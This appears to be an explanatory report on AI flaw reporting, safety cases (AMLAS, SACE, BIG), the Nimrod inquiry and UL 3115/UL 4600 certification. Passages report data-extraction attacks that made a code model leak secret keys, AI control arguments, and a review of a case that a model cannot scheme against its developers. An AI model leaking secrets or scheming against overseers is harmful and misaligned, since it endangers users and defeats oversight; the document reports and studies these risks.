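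The code in the newer release's training data came from a source that had filtered out much personal information. It had 91% fewer snippets with email addresses and 65% fewer with secret keys, but 69% more phone numbers, probably because nobody had filtered for them. Accidental leaks fell from 0.54% of prompts to 0.1%, while successful attacks rose from about 1.9% to 2.4%. Under the strongest type of attack, the newer model revealed secret keys more often, although its training data contained fewer of them.

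Rabin and colleagues infer that removing sensitive data is not enough to make a model leak less. The evidence is thin, because each subgroup contained at most a few dozen leaks and the attacks on the two releases used different pieces of code. The case for retesting is strong, because an assessor who relied on results from the older release would have overestimated one risk in the newer release and underestimated the other. DSRI emailed the findings to Ai2, which promptly replied that it would plan changes to later datasets.

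### From one contest to a reporting system

In March 2025, 34 authors from 24 organisations, including UL Research Institutes, Google and Microsoft, published *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a call for AI developers to accept flaw reports from outsiders. Longpre and Appel summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would use a standard report form that includes, where relevant, how often the bad output appears. Developers would pay bounties for flaws and offer *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, because a flaw in one model often exists in similar models from other companies.

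Other researchers quickly took up the proposals, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends similar coordination centres, report templates and legal protection. Developers have been slower to adopt them. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors. In 2026 they concluded that flaw reporting for AI "is not working at present".

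Longpre and colleagues' own remedy, FLARE-AI, is a free online form that can send one report to several developers, databases and public agencies. They consulted 49 experts on its design, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form drops the strict rule used at DEF CON and accepts any flaw, including behaviour that violates an "implicit policy". The diver could therefore report a dangerous plan even if the developer had never mentioned diving. Vendors can no longer avoid reports by writing a vague model card, but somebody has to decide what the unwritten policy is. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI, though Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

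## Lloyd's Register Foundation and York: research on how to argue that a system is safe

Anyone who wants to put a driverless car on the road has to argue that it is safe enough to use, which is harder than arguing in a flaw report that it fails in one particular way. The University of York, in northern England, had worked on the safety of engineered systems for about 30 years when it agreed in 2017 to study how to make that argument for robots and for software that learns. Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that owns the ship inspection company Lloyd's Register, provided most of the money.

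### Where the money comes from

Lloyd's Register is a *classification society*, which publishes technical rules for ships, inspects ships against them and records which ones comply. Shipowners and builders pay fees for this work, which is similar to what Lloyd's Register did for merchants and insurers in 1760. The University of York (2017) describes the Foundation as a charity, established in 2012, that gets part of its income from the profits of Lloyd's Register Group, the business that classifies ships and also sells other engineering and technical services.

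As at UL, income from inspection therefore pays for research. But UL's non-profits received a single large dividend, while the Foundation draws partly on continuing profits, so it has a closer interest in how the inspection business does. Lloyd's Register could earn fees from autonomous ships if regulators required independent checks on them. However, York gives its guidance away, so competitors can use it too. One competitor is the Norwegian classification society DNV, whose *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* describes joint work with York on guidance for autonomous vessels.

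The research programme grew out of the Foundation's 2016 review of robotics, which named assurance and regulation, and safety in particular, as one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from robots and autonomous systems. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme began in January 2018 under John McDermid, a York professor of software safety, with £10 million pledged by the Foundation and £2 million by the university. By the time it closed in 2023, it had funded 26 *demonstrator projects*, in which outside teams tried out safety methods on particular kinds of machine.

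Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened in May 2024. University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* describes it as a partnership with the Foundation but does not give each partner's share of the £10 million. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. If that figure covers both phases, and the first programme received everything the Foundation had pledged, the Foundation's share of the new Centre is about £3.9 million. The philanthropists Irwin and Joan Jacobs also gave £2 million for doctoral scholarships, which may be part of the £10 million.

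The university calls the Centre "neutral, independent, and trusted". That is a fair description of its relationship with the companies that build AI, but less so of its relationship with the inspection industry, whose profits help pay for the Centre.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

For a hair dryer, a committee decides what every maker must show, and a laboratory checks it. In a safety case, the developer instead states what must be true for the system to be acceptably safe, then defends that statement to a regulator or customer.

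The case has three parts. A *claim* is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the car detects pedestrians at this crossing in time to stop". The *evidence* includes test results, design records and inspection reports. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones that somebody can test. Engineers often draw the case as a tree using Goal Structuring Notation, with separate boxes for the assumptions. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can then point to the box that is wrong.

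The argument is easy to overlook because test results can look convincing without it. If a car has passed 500 trials at a crossing, somebody still has to explain why 500 is enough and why the trials resemble the streets where people will drive the car.

This approach suits new technology because no committee yet knows which tests to require for it. It also lets the developer propose its own pass criterion, which causes much of the dispute over safety cases.

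### AMLAS and the pedestrian crossing

York's best-known method deals with the part of a machine that has learned from data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and 17 activities. Each stage ends with the developer filling in a template for one branch of the safety argument. Most stages use the example of a camera system that looks for people at a pedestrian crossing, but its numbers are illustrative and the example is not a complete safety case.

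Engineers start with the car as a whole, asking how a mistake by the learned component could contribute to an accident, and write a requirement to control that risk. In the example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 3.6 seconds. The requirement does not mention neural networks, and engineers may relax it if another part of the car or a human driver would detect a pedestrian the component missed.

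Hawkins and colleagues let whoever assesses the whole car decide what level of risk is acceptable. That level might come from an existing standard, the performance of the system that the new one replaces, or the judgement of experts and users. The AMLAS argument then includes an explicit assumption that the assessors got the requirements right.

Next, the engineers turn "identify pedestrians" into measurable requirements. The software draws a box around each person it finds, and no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. The component must locate its target feature to within 5 pixels and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must also work across the expected range of lighting and for people in any pose.

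A useless component could meet the 0.93 accuracy requirement. If accuracy means the share of camera frames that the component judges correctly, and only 5% of frames contain a person, a component that never reports anybody scores 0.95. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and note that some errors are more dangerous than others. For example, mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 70 mph sign is worse than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. They ask for domain experts to review the requirements, or for engineers to simulate a car that obeys them and see whether it behaves safely. They do not derive the 0.93 figure, and in a real case an assessor should examine closely where it came from.

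In the third stage, which concerns data, developers have to specify how closely the images must match the car's future surroundings, which conditions they must cover, how accurately people must label them, and how the examples should be balanced between groups and situations. For instance, the camera must be in the same position as on the finished car, and labellers must all mark the same point on a pedestrian, such as the edge of the body nearest the road.

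The number of images needed to cover every situation grows very quickly. In a related example, a system sorts road signs into 43 types. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, that makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A hundred images of each would mean almost 1.7 million images, and the set would still leave out dirt on the lens. Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems, so they ask the developer to identify the gaps and explain why each is tolerable. This is reasonable, but some gaps exist because the situation is dangerous and nobody can ethically collect many examples of it, such as films of small children running in front of fast cars.

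The developers split the images into three sets. They train the model on one and check their progress on another. A separate team keeps the third away from them and fills it with images of realistic situations that might make the model fail. If the developers could see this set, they could adjust the model until it handled those particular images, and learn little about how it would handle others.

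In the fourth stage, training, developers typically produce many candidate models and record why they chose one. The choice is often a compromise. Five models may all exceed the minimum accuracy for every type of object, but each may be best at a different type. The best model for a city may also not be the best for the countryside. If the candidates do badly in bright sunlight, the team goes back to collect more sunny images.

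The people who verify the chosen model must work independently of those who built it, and should be more independent when the danger is greater. They must check every safety requirement by testing, mathematical proof, or both. A proof is usually weaker evidence than it sounds. A mathematician may be able to prove that a network gives the same answer when every pixel in one image changes by less than 0.06, but Hawkins and colleagues observe that a user learns little from this about how the network will perform in rain.

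In the last stage, the engineers put the model into the car and plan for its mistakes. If the developers assumed daylight, the car has to measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark. If a parked van hides a pedestrian for a few frames, the system can keep tracking the person, who must still be nearby. The engineers then test the whole system in simulation, with real hardware and on test tracks. They repeat the deployment stage whenever they update the component, so AMLAS at least has a procedure for dealing with retraining, which puts AI certificates out of date.

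This version of the crossing example has a lower accuracy target, 80%, which the model cannot meet on every frame, so the car takes a majority vote over several consecutive frames. If a component is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated, a majority of five frames will be right about 94% of the time. But consecutive frames look very similar. A low sun that hides a pedestrian in the first frame will probably hide them in the other four, and then the vote adds almost nothing. A good safety case would have to show how closely the errors are related.

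AMLAS thus specifies which questions developers should answer, but developers supply the numbers. It concentrates on *supervised learning*, in which people label the right answers in advance and the model stops learning before anyone uses it. People can label whether a crossing has a person on it, but a chatbot's reply to a frightened patient has no such label, so the method transfers poorly to language models.

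### From the component to the whole system

A machine can be dangerous even if a component inside it meets all its requirements. York's later method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), therefore starts from the machine and its surroundings. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an eight-stage, repeating process for systems that make decisions without direct human control in complex but known conditions. In the crossing example, engineers using AMLAS assume that 50 metres is the right distance, but under SACE they would have to justify it by examining the brakes, the road and what pedestrians do.

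*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds ethics above both methods. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety alongside concerns such as privacy and equity; an integrated one connects the social, ethical and technical parts; and a grounded one keeps to established safety practice. The ethical part comes from a third York method, PRAISE, or Principles-based Ethics Assurance. This part matters because an average can hide who bears the risk. A detector that finds 99% of walking adults and 90% of people in wheelchairs could meet a target for pedestrians as a whole, and an engineer who looked only at the total would not notice the difference between the two groups.

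BIG also covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. These are hard to fit into a safety case, which by definition covers a specific use in a specific setting, because one model may have thousands of uses its developer doesn't know about. Habli and colleagues keep the whole-system approach, and for the model itself they adapt an argument structure from *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on advanced AI. A developer using that structure can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems it has reason to trust.

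Each of these needs evidence, and *Safety Cases* acknowledges that little exists. It rates 16 possible arguments on how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. Monitoring, test environments and reading a model's written-out reasoning do best, but none gets full marks on all three scales. BIG shows developers where to put the evidence, but for now they will often have none.

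The "world-first" claim in the title of Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* depends heavily on the word "comprehensive", because *Safety Cases* had proposed overall safety cases for advanced AI a year earlier.

### Two demonstrator projects

In the AMLAS example, the car hands control to the driver when it gets dark, but the driver may have been looking at a phone. Safe-SCAD, one of five demonstrators described in the University of York's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence in robotics* (2019), addressed this problem. Teams from the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and York planned to study how a car can safely return control to a safety driver, given how aware the driver is of the road. They also planned to consider the car's machine learning and how well people monitor it. An assessor who tested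 only the software could rate a car highly even if it hands over control too late for the driver to react.

CSI: Cobot, a project led from the universities of Sheffield and York, dealt with factory robots, which manufacturers have traditionally kept in cages so that nobody can walk into a moving arm. It aimed to show how new safety techniques could protect workers who share a space with an uncaged robot, and to convince the people who have to approve such robots.

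The 2019 announcement was published before the work began, so it contains aims but no findings. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* covers all 26 projects and credits them with helping partners to understand and tackle the problem of safety assurance. That describes what the partners learned, but a factory manager would also want to know how often the robot stopped when it should have and how often it stopped for no reason.

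A third project from the same round was closer to ordinary certification. The Australian National University proposed an automatic rating for autonomous systems, modelled on the New Car Assessment Programme, which rates the safety of cars. Buyers can use a rating much more easily than a safety case, but someone must first decide what to test, and safety cases exist because that is hard to decide.

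### Who uses the methods

The programme's own account of its influence, University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, lists 169 peer-reviewed papers, more than 1,000 people trained, and contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications. The Foundation adds that experts from the Centre contributed to BSI's draft framework for validating AI in healthcare, and that McDermid reviewed a British government paper on frontier AI and gave evidence to a House of Lords committee. It is hard to tell from these lists what any of the contributions changed.

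Outside sources confirm a narrower kind of uptake, mostly among researchers. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of required evidence. The first version of AMLAS came out before York had tested it on case studies, so this is useful confirmation that a team can follow the guidance to the end. The railway researchers say that SACE strongly influenced their method, which they intend for trains still at the concept stage. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reviews AMLAS alongside guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA. DNV's partnership shows interest from a company that could one day use the results to assess ships.

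Safety cases have spread much further than York's versions of them, and most of that spread was not due to York. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration was already asking makers of infusion pumps for safety cases, and international standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste recommended them. For AI, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) found support for such cases in NASA reports and in a planned standard for AI in road vehicles, but no explicit mention of them in EASA's guidance on machine learning. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety cases of autonomous products, is part of the same trend.

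Feakins, Habli and Morgan report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases now feature in the safety policies of leading frontier AI developers. All three work at York, but an outside review of a safety case from Google DeepMind, published in 2026, supports them on the main point.

### The Nimrod and the case for what everyone believed

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, became the evidence that critics of safety cases usually cite.

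The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the case with a project team from the Ministry of Defence. The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints findings that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One hazard with both labels was a catastrophic fire at a duct. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly.

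Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a belief, shared by nearly everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the passage, in which he writes that they therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes his description of the work as an "archaeological" exercise. The people preparing the safety case dug up old design documents when they should have analysed the aircraft afresh.

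Critics say that people who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. The 2018 study of practitioners lists this *confirmation bias* among the standard objections to safety cases, along with a lack of guidance on how to build good arguments, dependence on a healthy regulatory culture, and a failure to express uncertainty. AI developers have an additional motive, because a finished case lets them release a product.

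The Nimrod is an imperfect example of confirmation bias, because rushed work and a misleading handover explain the failure more simply. It is also odd evidence against writing hazards down, since the list showed that much of the work was unfinished, and anyone who counted the open entries could have stopped the process. Haddon-Cave blamed how people had done the work, and concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", presumably so that authors would start by looking for danger. The Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) reports that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one.

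One crash cannot show whether safety cases prevent accidents overall. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls the extent of their benefit inconclusive. Industries that use them also tend to have strict regulators and experienced engineers, so it would be hard to credit the documents for a good safety record.

### How to make authors look for what is wrong

The obvious remedy is to have somebody else review the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to *scheme*, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. The reviewers worked through every element of the argument, and two of them took separate branches and then criticised each other's work. They found that the top claim was incomplete, that key terms lacked proper definitions, and that some steps gave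 no reason why the evidence supported the claim. These gaps don't prove that the model could scheme, but they do show that careful outsiders could find flaws in an argument that a capable developer had published.

But the Nimrod had an independent adviser too, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave complained that both it and the ministry had failed to ask "some intelligent questions". Reviewers need time and scepticism as well as independence, and it helps if nobody punishes them for a delay. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for reforming safety cases, adds that outside reviewers usually arrive near the end, when changes are expensive.

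It therefore has authors search for *defeaters* as they go. A defeater is information that would undermine some step of the argument, and authors must record each one with their answer to it. In the crossing example, "all five frames may fail for the same reason" is a defeater for the majority vote. A team can go further and write a *counter-case*, a full argument that the system is unsafe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a sensible division of labour. It accepts that developers will reason towards the conclusion they want, lets them build the strongest case for safety they can, and relies on a systematic search for defeaters to attack it. Courts work in roughly the same way, and both approaches depend on the challengers being as well funded as the side they challenge.

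Authors can also state how sure they are, which a diagram of boxes tends to hide. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true and its authors are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all ten claims hold is only about 60%. If they are related, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The percentages are still the authors' opinions, and an overconfident team will give figures that are too high, but a reviewer can ask why a figure is 95% and not 80%.

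The arithmetic favours short arguments, and *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, draws the same lesson from the Nimrod. The aircraft's safety case had distracted people from the simple requirement that fuel and sources of ignition should not meet outside the combustion chamber. The report advises engineers to avoid design features they cannot defend briefly, and to prefer proven theory and large safety margins. A neural network that reads camera images has little of either. A designer could still follow the advice by adding something simpler around it, such as a limiter that slows the car at every mapped crossing regardless of the camera's output, so that much less depends on the 0.93.

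## UL 3115 and UL 4600: certifying products that contain AI

UL Solutions launched a certification service for AI products in November 2025. It assesses each product against UL 3115, which it wrote itself and published on 31 October. The pass criterion is therefore chosen by the certifier rather than proposed by the developer, as it is in a safety case. UL 4600, an older UL standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but leaves others to decide how safe the product must be.

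### An outline instead of a standard

UL 3115 is an *Outline of Investigation*. UL Solutions writes outlines for emerging technologies that have no established UL standard (UL Solutions, 2025). UL's *Product Glossary* describes them as certification documents that are "not consensus documents" and whose content and copyright belong to UL LLC, part of UL Solutions. A product can earn the UL Mark by meeting either an outline or a standard.

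A standard takes longer. Anyone can propose one, or an amendment to one, through ULSE's online system. A technical committee then votes over one to two months. Other interested parties can comment but not vote, and a negative vote or comment leads to another round. ULSE also allows appeals, for instance when a committee approves a requirement that conflicts with a national installation code (ULSE, 2025).

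Jennifer Scanlon, the chief executive of UL Solutions, described how the company draws up an outline in *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap* (Brady, 2026). Its engineers and scientists ask customers what worries them, then consider what else the customers should worry about. The customers know their products well, but Scanlon mentioned no role for regulators, rival certifiers or the people whom a bad product might hurt. All of these groups could at least comment on a committee's draft.

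The main argument for an outline is speed. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), chief scientist Robert Slone says the company can update an outline quickly, which matters when the technology changes every few months. Outlines are also common. *Current UL Outlines*, a catalogue from the German standards publisher DIN Media, lists 293 of them, on subjects such as electric vehicle charging connectors, and classes them as "pre-standards".

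UL 3115 may become a standard fairly soon. CPSC's *UL 3115* (2026) announces a kickoff meeting on 9 June 2026 for a ULSE technical committee on a "Standard for Safety of AI-Based Products", with the agency's staff taking part. The committee has the same number as the outline, so if a standard is published, buyers may have to check whether a certificate refers to the standard or the outline. Some people already mistake the outline for a standard. Omniconn, one of the first two companies to earn a certificate, announced that it had met "a new international standard".

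### What UL 3115 covers

UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* sorts the subjects into three groups:

- Technical: robustness and reliability, risk management, quality management, and *functional safety*, which concerns the parts of a product that must work correctly to protect people.
- Ethical: fairness and bias, and the privacy and protection of data.
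- Governance: how the developer collects and analyses data, keeps records, and manages the product from design to retirement.

Human control and oversight belong to both the ethical and governance groups, while transparency and explainability belong to all three. At the launch, UL Solutions also named accountability and security among the attributes.

The outline applies to fault detection in machinery, safety functions in circuit breakers, heating and cooling controls, object recognition, and customer-service software built on a language model. It supplements the ordinary standard for each product, so a circuit breaker that contains AI must still meet the requirements for circuit breakers.

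These products fail in very different ways. A circuit breaker that trips too late can start a fire, and an engineer can time the delay. There is no agreed limit on how often a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. One document can cover both products only by asking general questions, such as whether the developer has identified the risks, or by leaving assessors to set limits for each product. UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), the contract for its AI safety certificates, allows the second approach by letting the company develop criteria for a product when none exist.

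UL Solutions' public descriptions of the scheme contain no thresholds, such as a maximum error rate for a robust product, a maximum difference in results between groups of users, a required number of stress tests, or the amount of explanation a transparent product must provide. They also don't specify whether a product must pass on every subject or can offset a weak result with a strong one. The *What's New* page of UL's standards shop lists UL 3115 among recent publications, so someone who buys the document may learn more. Someone who knows only that a product has the mark has no figure comparable to the leakage-current limit for a hair dryer.

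### From application to mark

The customer and UL Solutions first agree on the product's intended use, its AI functions and the scope of the evaluation. UL Solutions then selects the requirements, which the contract describes as "identified solely by UL". The customer supplies design documents and development procedures, and may have to allow a code review or demonstrate the product.

Assessors examine the product and its user interface, including any control that lets a person override the software. They then review the developer's quality and risk management, followed by its evidence on design, testing and, where relevant, cybersecurity. Finally, they present their findings, offer what UL Solutions calls "remediation support", and decide whether to certify the product.

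It is unclear how much testing this involves. The launch announcement promised "testing and assessments". In May 2026 Slone said UL Solutions was delivering the service "entirely through document review", with no physical testing, but later in the same interview he said "we test how a system responds under different conditions". In July, according to UL Solutions' *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026), the vice president Jason Chan told a forum in Seoul that the framework evaluates how AI systems behave in real operating conditions.

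UL Solutions' account of its work for Qcells, an energy company, partly reconciles these statements. Qcells performed tests itself, and UL Solutions watched demonstrations and reviewed the evidence. If that is typical, a certificate depends heavily on the applicant's own tests. An assessor who is present can still ask difficult questions or request another demonstration, but has less control than a laboratory that chooses the test and takes the measurements.

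A customer whose product passes receives a certificate valid for three years and a report on the assessment and its criteria. UL Solutions carries out surveillance every year for a separate fee, and the customer must allow unannounced inspections. The customer must also keep a record of complaints and promptly tell UL Solutions if it learns that the product could create a substantial hazard. UL Solutions limits its liability for an incorrect certificate to the fees the customer has paid.

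This follow-up is stricter than what some of the company's other certificates require. Under UL Solutions' *Functional Safety Certificate Services* (2023), a product certificate lasts five years without surveillance. A shorter term makes sense for AI because developers change it more often.

The contract also forbids customers from suggesting in advertising that any UL company is "endorsing or certifying the Product". That is an odd restriction in a contract for certification, and UL Solutions' own press releases describe products as certified. A lawyer might distinguish between finding that a product meets listed requirements and vouching for it, but few people who see the mark will make that distinction.

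### The first certificates: Qcells and Omniconn

On 12 March 2026 UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates, for the Qcells Energy Management System and the Omniconn Platform 4.0.

The Qcells software helps data centres manage their electricity use. It combines weather forecasts, electricity prices, expected load and live equipment readings into a plan, which an operator must approve before any equipment acts on it. According to UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component*, the certificate covers only one identified component of the system.

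UL Solutions checked Qcells' documents against the requirements of UL 3115 and audited whether people on the project followed the written procedures. The evaluation also included stress tests and demonstrations of how the component behaves when something goes wrong. The assessors looked for approval steps, stated reasons for each recommendation, auditable records, and a way to undo a change.

They judged whether the component behaved "as intended" partly by comparing it with Qcells' own documents, including its design description and risk assessment. As with the model card in the OLMo contest, this comparison won't reveal a danger that the developer left out of its documents unless the assessor notices the omission.

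Suppose electricity prices jump on a hot afternoon and the software proposes reducing cooling in one server hall for 20 minutes. The certificate gives a buyer some reason to expect that the software will wait for an operator's approval and record why it proposed the change, and that the operator can reverse the change. It doesn't indicate how often such a plan would overheat the servers. UL Solutions has announced no error rate or number of trials for the component, and no comparison with the software the component might replace.

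The value of the approval step also depends on how carefully the operator reviews each plan. If 199 plans in every 200 are sound, an operator who approves them all without reading will be right 99.5% of the time and may see no reason to read them. Finding out whether operators catch the bad plans would require inserting some and watching real operators at work, but the published account mentions no such test.

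The published evidence supports only the conclusion that the component had certain safeguards and that they satisfied UL Solutions' assessors. Both companies claimed more. UL Solutions said it had confirmed that the component remains reliable as operations become more autonomous, and Youngchoon Park of Qcells said the certificate shows that collaboration between people and the software "is ready for data center operations".

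Omniconn, founded in the United Arab Emirates in 2020, makes software that brings a building's cooling, sensors, fire panels and other equipment together on one dashboard. UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations* gives the example of an office where the outdoor temperature rises earlier than forecast and the sunny side warms unusually fast. Omniconn's software recommends more cooling there and shows which zones are driving the demand. Staff can accept, change or decline the recommendation. A bad one would probably make the office somewhat less comfortable or waste some electricity.

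The platform also does more dangerous work, coordinating fire and life-safety signals and starting some automated procedures. UL Solutions says it assessed the whole platform for reliability, clear explanations, human override, accountability, cybersecurity and the safety of connected building systems. It does not describe the results of any test, such as one in which a fire signal arrives while the cooling software is adjusting the ventilation. A buyer needs separate evidence that the fire panels meet fire-safety standards, because the contract excludes any certification except for AI safety.

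The evaluation seems to have improved Omniconn's paperwork. Safety practices were already part of how the teams worked, but now they had to write down who was responsible for decisions about AI risk and how operators would learn about the software's limitations. This benefit is believable and matters when an experienced engineer leaves, but the evidence for it comes from the certifier and its client.

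Buyers should ask either company for the assessment report, which could show the criteria and how the product met them. Slone says a certificate applies to a specific version and use at a particular time, so buyers should also check that the report covers the version on offer and their intended use.

There is no clear sign that UL Solutions has issued further certificates. Brady counted two certified products on 19 March, and the company named no others in Slone's interview in May or its account of the Seoul forum in July. It may have issued some without publicity, and a buyer could look for them in Product iQ, its online directory of certification data.

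### What happens when the model changes

A customer must notify UL Solutions "whenever a change is made to the Product", and UL Solutions decides whether the change requires another assessment. If the customer doesn't give notice, the certificate becomes invalid. Taken literally, this rule would be very hard to follow. A company that updates its software every week would send 156 notices during the three years of a certificate. UL Solutions cited products that keep learning from their surroundings as a reason for launching the service, but it is unclear what counts as a single change to such a product.

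The contract does not specify how large a change must be to require new tests. UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026) for a different service, certifying a company's AI management system, are more specific. They list changes to models, algorithms, parameters, training data and outside suppliers, and require notice before the customer deploys any material change. The product contract would benefit from the same list.

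Suppliers could be a particular problem for customer-service software, because a shop may build its chatbot on another company's language model, which that company may change without the shop noticing. The contract requires customers to make their subcontractors cooperate with UL Solutions, but a small shop has little power over a large AI developer. The shop could reduce the problem by paying for a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one.

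Annual surveillance will catch only some of the changes that make a certified product worse. Its stated purpose is to confirm that the customer has adequate processes for continuing to meet the requirements. An assessor could find a good procedure for approving updates and still not know whether the latest update made the product worse. The contract lets UL Solutions ask for demonstrations during surveillance but does not require it to repeat the original tests. Customers also have a reason to describe a change as minor, because they pay for any further assessment.

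### UL 4600: a standard for the argument

UL 4600 covers self-driving vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was its lead technical contributor. He summed up the approach in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*: "We're not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case."

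In an early paper, Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues (2019) thank a drafting team from UL and Edge Case Research, a company Koopman co-founded. A larger panel then proposed changes, reviewed the text and voted on it. According to The Robot Report, the panel included makers of cars, aircraft and robots as well as universities, insurers and regulators. UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in 2020 and a second in 2022. The third, described in ULSE's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), added self-driving trucks.

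UL 4600 lists the subjects that a safety case must cover, so that developers do not overlook a known hazard. They can still choose their own sensors, computers and software. ULSE reports an example from Koopman in which a developer's vehicle manoeuvres around any pedestrians it detects and stops if it cannot go around them. A good reviewer would notice that neither action helps a pedestrian the vehicle has not detected. The developer would need a further argument about how often the vehicle misses pedestrians, and a method such as York's AMLAS could help with that.

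UL 4600 also covers the validation of machine learning, and the third edition deals with how a vehicle should behave after an incident. According to UL Solutions, the same edition defines one kind of *safety performance indicator* more precisely. These indicators measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose a developer claims that its trucks brake hard for imaginary obstacles no more than once in 10,000 kilometres, and the fleet's records show three such events in that distance. The claim is false, and the developer has to correct the trucks or revise the argument. When software is updated frequently, tracking these indicators works better than an annual visit, provided the developer measures the right things.

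UL states that UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. It does not settle whether a driverless truck should be as safe as an average human driver or ten times safer, so two developers could follow it with very different targets. Koopman and the panel had good reasons to leave this open. The acceptable number of deaths is a political question, and a fixed number would be hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a truck causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a developer would need about 300 million miles without one, and a major change to the software could make the earlier miles much less relevant.

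A law could set the required level of safety, which UL 4600 does not. The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require makers of self-driving trucks to produce a safety case showing that a truck is at least as safe as one without automated driving. ULSE recommends using UL 4600 to write the safety case. ULSE would gain influence if the bill passed, but the standard suits this purpose because it lists what a safety case must cover.

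*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. Experts on the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment. The independent audit should have caught the unfinished hazard list in the Nimrod safety case. It could easily miss a false assumption in a complete, well-organised argument, and the team's own experts may share that assumption.

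Developers do not have to make the safety case public. The assessor's report states how far the developer has followed the standard, but not what the case contains. This protects trade secrets but makes it hard for outsiders to find out which makers of self-driving vehicles use UL 4600 and how well. Interest in the standard is easier to document, though it does not show that a particular vehicle on the road has a good safety case. ULSE has reported that China is adopting UL 4600 as a national standard and that Japan's National Institute of Informatics is studying it. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), published by the engineering society SAE, treats the two standards as filling a gap that older car-safety standards leave for highly automated vehicles.

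### Writing the rules, selling advice and selling the certificate

UL Solutions wrote UL 3115, decides which of its requirements apply to a product, and charges a fee to judge whether the product meets them. The company also sells training and advice, which its *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* page lists alongside certification and the verification of marketing claims about AI.

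A company in this position can profit from making its requirements hard to understand, and its assessors may hesitate to fail a product that their colleagues helped to prepare. The customers who helped to identify the risks for the outline may also buy certificates.

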